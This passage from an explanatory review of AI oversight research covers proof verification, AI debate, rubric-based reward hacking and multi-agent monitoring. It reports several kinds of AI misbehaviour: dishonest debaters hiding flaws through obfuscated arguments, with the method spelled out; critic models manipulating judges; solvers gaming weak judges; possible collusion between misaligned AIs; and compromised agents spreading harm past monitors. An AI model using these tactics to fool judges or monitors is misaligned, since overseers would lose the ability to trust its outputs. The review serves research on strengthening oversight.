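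*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) attributes some of these false alarms to steps that hold only under assumptions stated in the problem. For example, replacing √(x²) with x is wrong in general but right if the problem says x is positive. Checking each step on its own also can't show that a solution answers the intended question.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that has a model look for errors in one part of a proof at a time, but always shows it the full problem and proof. For each suspected error, a model that also sees all of this then decides whether the error is real and serious. One confirmed serious error is enough to reject the proof.

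Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with having a model judge the whole proof 16 times and counting the votes. When each method was limited to rejecting at most 5% of valid proofs, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of invalid competition proofs and voting rejected 38.4%. On research-level problems, the figures were 58.0% and 35.9%. Like Ought, Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the test data, so performance on new proofs could be lower.

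They also added their second check to the method from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks them one by one. With voting, the block method couldn't reject any invalid proofs without also rejecting a valid one. When a model reviewed each suspected error with the full proof in view, the combined method rejected 92.6% of invalid proofs and no valid ones. When the method was allowed to reject 5% of valid proofs, the second check raised the share of invalid proofs rejected only from 89.6% to 94.4%.

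The second check also matters because an argument can contain a mistake and still reach a true conclusion. Using stronger models, Nie and colleagues found errors in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they reviewed, and human experts confirmed the errors. The main conclusions still held after the errors were corrected, but a strict weakest-link rule would have rejected all 11 papers.

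## Can an arguer choose a split that hides the flaw?

Ought's judges checked every step of an argument, which becomes impractical when there are thousands of steps. Debate is an oversight method in which the judge may need to check only one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other. They take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In recursive debate, one AI breaks its claim into subclaims and the opponent picks one to dispute. The first AI then breaks that subclaim down, and so on until they disagree about something the judge can check directly.

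*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI proposes a large change to some software, and its opponent claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it. The opponent disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

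If every claim splits into ten subclaims, six rounds of splitting produce a million claims at the bottom, but the judge checks only one. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could in principle use debate to settle any question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find a false subclaim. An opponent who picks a true subclaim instead will lose, because the judge will find nothing wrong with it.

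### The obfuscated arguments problem

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this assumption had caused serious trouble in practice. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

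Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime, although it is 89 × 97. A number that isn't prime must have a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 93. So the debater divides the numbers from 2 to 92 into seven ranges (2 to 14, 15 to 27 and so on) and claims that none of them contains a factor. Six of these subclaims are true, and the one about 80 to 92 is false.

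An opponent could find the false one by trying all 91 numbers. But if the number is the product of two random primes with 300 digits each, no known method will find a factor in a feasible time. A computer can still show quickly that such a number isn't prime. For example, if 15 were prime, 2¹⁴ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. It leaves 4, which proves that 15 isn't prime without finding 3 or 5. So with the larger number, both debaters can know that one subclaim is false without being able to tell which.

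If a debater splits a claim into 100 subclaims and one is false, an opponent who picks one at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A judge would have to check 50 subclaims for an even chance of finding it. If the debater can split the false subclaim in the same way, the opponent's chance falls to 1 in 10,000 after two rounds and 1 in a million after three.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these would prove F. Because F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A, then F"; otherwise it is "A". The debater can defend each of them with two more statements, chosen so that both are true if the statement they support is true and exactly one is false if it isn't. This gives four statements,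 one of them false, and the next round gives eight, again with one false. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

A judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can look much like obfuscated ones. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. In both cases one debater says a flaw is unlikely, and the other insists there is one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime number example would fool a judge, because a proof that the quick test works looks much simpler than a search for factors. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. Two honest ones had reached about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

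The debaters may be unable to avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument for someone to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in steps a person can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

### Missing information and infeasible computation

An obfuscated argument can defeat a judge who sees everything. In the three-bit file, a judge who saw one bit lacked information, and seeing the other two would have solved the problem at once. In the argument about primes, the judge can see the number and every range. Together these determine which range contains a factor, but working it out would take too long. The statistical limit on local views doesn't capture this difficulty, because it describes an ideal judge who makes perfect use of whatever they see.

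Adding a date to a sentence can restore missing context, but no rewrite or summary can supply a factor that nobody has found. Keeping the argument whole would not help either, because the judge would still face the same calculation.

Missing context is also a problem in debate. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could create a misleading impression using only correct claims, which left the opponent with no false claim to dispute. They therefore added a question to each round about which debater's answer to the main question was better, given everything both had said. The opponent could dispute the answer to this added question and explain what was misleading. This gives the judge the missing context, but only if the opponent can identify the false impression.

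### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover makes and defends the argument, and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward if its answer matches one drawn at random using that probability.
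2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A program uses these probabilities to draw a random set of true-or-false answers, then applies an agreed rule to see what they imply about the claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
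5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how the verdict compares with the estimator's probability.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%. The prover gains 0.3 on average if it said 40% was too low, and loses 0.3 on average if it said 40% was too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once a dishonest estimator contradicts itself or the human judge.

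Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator can assume that one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them.

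The prover's remaining option is to choose a subclaim, say that the estimator's 99% probability for it is too low, and let a person judge it. In 99 cases out of 100 the subclaim is true, and the prover gains 0.01. In the other case it is false, and the prover loses 0.99. On average the prover gains nothing unless it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is.

For this to work, the estimator has to describe how the subclaims depend on each other. If it treated all 100 as independent and gave each a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 37%, which would contradict its estimate that the main claim is false.

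### The guarantee and its main condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a certain average reward against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and its split is stable. They also prove that for any prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that limits the prover to about that reward multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right 80% of the time would therefore get about 80% of the reward for always being right, so it does best by telling the truth.

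A split is stable if small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can cause only a small error in the main claim's probability. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main verdict changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the split.

Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and the prover says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66 ÷ 17, or about 4. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake is enough to overturn it:

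| What the prover says | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds an error, if the main claim is false | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | At least 26% | About 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | At least 2% | 50 |
| All 100 steps of a proof are valid | 1 of 100 | At least 1% | 100 |

An honest prover can lose if the split is unstable. Suppose all 100 steps of a proof are valid. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 99% chance of being right. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, so the prover gains very little by showing that a step is valid. An honest estimator would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument.

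Prover-estimator debate therefore prevents obfuscated arguments from winning but can't distinguish them from true arguments that are just as delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that it will reject both, because this errs on the side of safety. They suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It isn't clear how many important questions have stable arguments. Claims about safety may often lack them, since a single faulty part can make a robot dangerous.

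The guarantee has other weaknesses. The computation the estimator needs can grow eightfold with each extra subclaim, because it has to consider every combination of true and false answers. Splitting a claim into 100 parts at once would be impossible in practice, so the prover would have to use a few parts at a time over several rounds. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly, but the researchers have since fixed the error.

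### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to use stability that doesn't require the opponent to know which subclaims are false. The opponent calculates how sensitive the arguer's split is to errors. If the split is too sensitive, the arguer loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the result, and the debate continues from there.

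If ρ is at most 4 in every round, a three-round debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would expose it 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every bottom-level subclaim instead would take 970,299 judgements. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

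Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. With d rounds, the number of judgements needed grows in proportion to ρᵈ, even if the checker sees the entire argument and has an honest opponent's help. Seeing the entire argument shows the checker how the claims fit together, but not which of the bottom-level claims a person would reject. More context wouldn't remove the limit here, which is the number of judgements, or the one in the prime number example, which is computing time.

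### Training AIs to debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. The experiments used small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. The larger models did not learn reliably either.

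Guan and Hou blame the result on a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn. The models may also have been too weak for the task. In a sample debate, the prover wrote subclaims that had little to do with the main claim, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage. The debates were short and didn't test obfuscated arguments. Even so, the experiment shows that a theorem about ideal play doesn't guarantee that training will work. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should put learning at its centre.

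A simpler form of debate has had more success. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. When a second AI criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The judge read the whole solution and the critique, so the experiment didn't test whether an opponent can find a flaw hidden by repeated splitting.

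The critics also learned to manipulate the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, they won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a summary also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even with a limit the critics used capital letters and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes critics that first agreed with a solution, then attacked it in the final message, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, although the solver's accuracy still rose. The danger of such manipulation led Christiano to propose showing judges very little.

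How much debate helps also depends on the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat hearing from a single AI only if the judge was capable enough. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people correct their initial views, while its effects on weaker AI judges ranged from significant gains to losses. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, adding rounds helped when a solver had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

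All these methods need two AIs that are trying to beat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that AIs that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. The opponent might then notice the false subclaim but deliberately dispute a true one.

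## What happens when an AI is trained on separately checked criteria?

Kenton and colleagues could compare their AI's mathematics with correct answers, but medical advice and many other kinds of work have no answer key. For these, developers increasingly write a list of criteria for each question, have a judge check the model's answer against each criterion, and train the model to raise its total score. If the check has a weakness, the model will tend to learn to exploit it, because it produces many answers during training and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

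### How rubric rewards work

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge or a program gives each answer a score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the score comes from a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to calculate it. In explicit aggregation, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion in the rubric, and a formula combines the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall score.

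Explicit aggregation is the more common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give desirable criteria positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights, then ignore the signs when adding:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical attention. Answer A tells them to go to hospital now and says nothing else. Answer B gives tips on thermometers and feeding but doesn't mention a doctor.

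| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends frequent feeds | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for babies | −2 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Reward | | 6 ÷ 12 = 50% | 8 ÷ 12 = 67% |

Answer B scores higher, although it leaves out the one thing the parent needs to know, which is to get urgent care. That criterion already has the largest weight, but it would need a weight above 6 to outweigh the two easy criteria together. The rubrics in the sample that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed averaged about 26 criteria per question, so a single criterion could rarely outweigh the rest.

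The judge in these experiments read the question, the complete answer and all the criteria at once. The rubric split its assessment into separate criteria, so the judge might notice that an answer was misleading but could report it only if a criterion covered it. Checking each criterion in a separate call changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

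Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions. They trained it on each set twice, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

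Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the model's reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the model's newly credited progress in medicine. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

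The results were similar on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3%, then fell to 27.7% as training continued. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In about a third, the criterion asked for two things and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. Correct details can hide a false one in a similar way when a checker reads a claim whole. Other mistakes included crediting a statement that the answer only hinted at, and accepting an answer that was on topic but never made the required claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Splitting compound criteria further might prevent the first kind of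 mistake.

### When the rubric leaves things out

Using a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

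The judges without a rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters. As the model met more of the criteria, its answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims of every kind.

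Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they contain. They found that 90.2% of the weight was for containing something, such as a particular fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. It is fairly easy to list the facts a good answer should include, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of "contains this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids this" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

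On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02. That fits the explanation, although the questions differ too. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational, and they trained each version of the model only once.

The comparison may also have favoured the original model. The instructions for judging without a rubric included conciseness among the five qualities and required a long answer with several errors to score below a shorter, accurate one. A judge who cared more about thoroughness might have chosen differently, and no doctor compared the answers. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain by a judge's preferences.

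The researchers found a warning sign that can reveal a failing judge but not an incomplete rubric. They had the model answer questions with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking around the time the panel's score peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until near the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

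### Exploiting a check without intending to deceive

The experiment gives no evidence that the model meant to deceive anyone. The model never saw the rubric during training, so it couldn't have planned around the criteria. The algorithm reinforced whatever scored well. Long answers full of relevant-sounding facts scored well, and a model can come to write them without aiming to create a false belief. The researchers also didn't test whether the model treated its false claims as true, so those claims may simply be errors.

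The experiment shows that training can lead a model to exploit gaps in a divided check even when nobody intends it. A developer who watched only the rubric score would have concluded that the model's medical advice was improving. A deceptive system that knew the criteria might exploit the same gaps more effectively, but the experiment didn't include one.

### The case for separate verdicts

Trainers could instead drop the separate verdicts and ask the judge which answer is better overall. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue that this weakens the signal about each criterion.

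Suppose a judge compares two stories using ten equally important criteria, one of which is originality. Let Δ be how much more original the first story is. When asked only about originality, the judge prefers the first story with probability σ(βΔ), where β is the judge's sensitivity and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When asked for an overall verdict, the judge prefers it with probability σ(β(αΔ + Z)), where α = 1/10 is the weight of originality and Z is the combined effect of the other nine criteria.

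A small change in originality therefore moves the overall verdict only about a tenth as much as it moves a verdict on originality alone. The information a verdict carries about Δ depends on the square of this effect, so the overall verdict carries about a hundredth as much information about originality. With K equally weighted criteria, the ratio is about 1/K².

This result assumes that preferences follow the S-shaped curve, that neither comparison is close to certain, that the differences on the other criteria stay fixed, and that both judges are equally sensitive. If the overall judge were ten times as sensitive to a given difference in its weighted total, the dilution would disappear. The factor of 100 applies to single verdicts. Checking ten criteria separately takes ten verdicts, so the advantage for the same number of verdicts is a factor of about 10.

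The theorem's most important assumption is that overall quality is a weighted sum of the listed criteria. That sum leaves out faults that nobody listed and misleading arrangements of true facts. The theorem is about how efficiently a model can learn the criteria, and learning them efficiently would not add the missing ones.

Motwani and colleagues also trained models on a single criterion for story writing. Performance on that criterion improved throughout the 200 steps, but overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps, keeps the earlier ones in the score, and compares answers in pairs. Human annotators preferred the resulting model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method changes several things at once, so this result doesn't show how much the separate verdicts contributed.

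### Grouping criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the verdicts. It describes training another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and measuring its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed by physicians, about whether an answer suits the person's situation. Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that advice to seek emergency care should not be buried in a wordy answer.

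The incentive was visible before any training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without explaining it, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase did.

The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it, which applies the weakest-link rule within each group. If a group has three criteria and an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the first two, meeting the third earns only a quarter of the group's weight on average. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

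For the baby with a fever, one group might combine urgent care with avoiding aspirin, and another might combine temperature with feeding. Answers A and B would then each satisfy one group and score 50%. Grouping removes B's lead but doesn't reverse it, because the groups' scores are still added together. A failure clause could cancel the second group's credit if an answer offers home care in place of urgent care, which would reduce B's score to zero.

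| How the reward was calculated | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added separately | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added separately, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Added separately, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

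Changing how the verdicts were combined helped, but changing the weights didn't. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices.

On both measures, one overall score did about as well as ProRubric and better than separate verdicts, so any dilution did not outweigh the benefits here. This isn't a direct test of the theorem, because the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 instead of comparing pairs. Another result supports the worry about losing information. When the whole rubric became a single pass-or-fail group, about two thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards, so the algorithm could learn nothing from them.

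No version recovered the untrained model's appropriateness, so the sum can't be the whole explanation. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with separate verdicts and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that rubrics leave important things out, although the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the test. The sum and the omissions probably each explain part of the loss.

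The effect also varied by subject. On a similar measure, ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, two AI judges that compared whole answers without a rubric disagreed almost completely about whether training had helped.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, still add up the scores for each criterion, but they remove a random selection of criteria at each training step. Removing 30% to 50% works best. They score all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A trick such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to seem well organised then no longer earns a reward every time.

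In the baby example, removing either the temperature or the feeding criterion puts Answer A ahead, while removing the urgent-care or aspirin criterion leaves B ahead. Across the four cases, B still leads by an average of 1.5 points of weight, compared with 2 on the full rubric. Yang and colleagues show that, in general, dropping criteria shrinks the average difference between answers but doesn't change which answer is ahead on average, before the algorithm rescales the scores. Dropping criteria also adds noise, especially when an answer's lead depends on one criterion. They suggest that this noise makes the AI slower to learn narrow tricks, but they haven't established that it explains their results.

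The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then scored them on different benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the largest model, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak score barely changed, and most of the gain came from a slower decline. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropping. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none.

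Near-duplicate criteria make random dropping less effective. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing such criteria together raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all these results come from single training runs. When Motwani and colleagues tried random dropping on story writing, the win rate against the original model rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

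Dropping criteria requires one extra setting and no extra calls to the judge, and it seems to help most against a judge's mistakes on particular criteria. It does little about faults that the rubric leaves out. The stronger judge in that study also used rubrics, so its scores could have missed such faults too. Grouping can change which answer gets the higher reward, so it is better suited to a rubric where one failure should outweigh many small successes. But someone has to decide which criteria belong together, and a failure clause covers only failures that its writer foresaw. Neither study tested the two repairs together. A developer who used both would still need judges without a rubric, kept out of training, to look for unlisted faults.

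## What can be seen when work is divided among several agents?

In rubric training, one model writes the whole answer and the developer divides only the checking. When several AI agents share a job, each agent also sees only part of the work, so it may help produce something misleading without noticing.

### What a lead agent tells its subagents

In a common design, a lead agent receives the request, breaks it into tasks and writes instructions for other agents, called subagents. Each subagent usually sees only its instructions and whatever it finds with its tools, not the original conversation or the other subagents' work. It sends back a result, often a short summary, and the lead agent combines the results. Information can be lost when the lead agent writes the instructions and again when the subagents shorten what they found.

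Suppose the robot company asks a lead agent for a safety report. One subagent reads the test log and reports 200 successful stops in March. Another reads the maintenance records and reports that engineers installed new emergency-stop software on 2 April. The lead agent then asks a third subagent to write up the tests, but gives it only the first subagent's findings. The third subagent describes the March trials accurately, and readers conclude that the robot now in the warehouse has passed its test. The report misleads them as badly as the one with the two April dates, though no agent intended it to.

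*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a milder version of this problem, which Anthropic had when it built a research tool. At first, the lead agent gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also suggested that subagents save their work where the lead agent can consult it, so that the lead agent relies less on their accounts of it.

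A lead agent with subagents scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test of research tasks. The design was expensive because such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic thought it suited broad searches better than jobs whose parts depend heavily on each other, such as most programming.

Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, argued against the design that same month in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). In its example, a lead agent splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird. One subagent misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the full request would help, but their work might still clash in style because neither sees what the other is doing. Cognition attributed this to the unstated decisions involved in every action.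 It recommended a single agent that keeps the whole history, with summaries when it gets too long.

Some failures also happen because one agent has information that another needs but doesn't pass it on. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures into 14 kinds, grouped under system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the result. In one case, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but tried the email address anyway and didn't tell the supervisor. Newer models may communicate better than these 2025 systems did, but an agent still can't pass on a fact if it has no reason to think that another agent needs it.

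### How one bad agent affects the others

Mistakes and manipulation can both spread when agents rely on each other's work. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) measured this in a simulated finance company with seven agents, which specialised in policy, customer service, risk, compliance, fraud, financial analysis and portfolio management. The policy, risk, fraud and compliance agents had to review each request to transfer money, and a fixed rule rejected the request if any of them objected.

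The researchers ran each request twice from the same starting data, once normally and once with part of the system compromised. They scored how far each agent's output differed from its output in the normal run, averaging a rule-based score and scores from two AI judges. Local harm is the total for the compromised agents, and global harm is the total for every agent that took part. Their main measure is the ratio between them:

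harm amplification = global harm ÷ local harm

Suppose four agents check a transfer and someone has compromised the risk agent. Its output differs from the normal run by 0.3, and the outputs of the policy, fraud and compliance agents differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Global harm, the sum of all four differences, is 0.9. Local harm, which counts only compromised agents, is 0.3, so the ratio of global to local harm is 3. If someone had also compromised the fraud agent and the four differences stayed the same, local harm would be 0.5 and the ratio would fall to 1.8, although global harm would still be 0.9.

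The table shows averages for the system without any defence. Impact is a separate score from 0 to 1 for how badly the whole run went, and it was about 0.05 in normal runs.

| What was compromised | Successful attacks | Local harm | Global harm | Ratio | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Several specialists together | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.30 |
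| Information that agents share | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Any of these parts, with a delayed or lasting effect | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.49 |

A single compromised specialist produced by far the highest ratio but the lowest impact, so the ratio is a poor guide to danger. The ratio is high partly because local harm is small when only one agent misbehaves. Harm outside the compromised part was also larger in that case, at 0.65 compared with 0.34 to 0.44, partly because more uncompromised agents were left to count.

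"Harm" is also too strong a word for what the researchers measured. The rule-based score counts any change from the normal run as harm, including different wording, and language models rarely write the same text twice. It would even count a fraud agent noticing something odd and objecting, which is what an overseer would want. The AI judges may have corrected for some of this.

Rahman and colleagues also tested a defence that reads one agent's complete record before the others receive its output. It compares the agent's task, the results its tools returned and its final answer. When the attack corrupted shared information, this check cut the attack's success rate from 71% to 5%. Against a single compromised specialist, it cut the rate from 58% to 25%. It did worst when the risk agent understated a risk. Half of those attacks still succeeded, perhaps because a risk rating is a judgement, which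 is harder to contradict than an account number.

The defence did not need to see all seven agents at once. Much of the evidence came from comparing what an agent's tools returned with what the agent reported, and one agent's record contains both. But the defence raised many false alarms. The system completed 97% to 100% of ordinary requests without a defence and 60% to 88% with this one. Giving the checker a longer history helped in some cases but not consistently. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

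One agent's record does not help a monitor if nothing in it is unusual. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, found that monitors seeing one step at a time lost the signal of harm when every step looked ordinary, as the total variation limit predicts. They also found that seeing the assembled result could restore that signal.

### Persuasion spread over eight weeks

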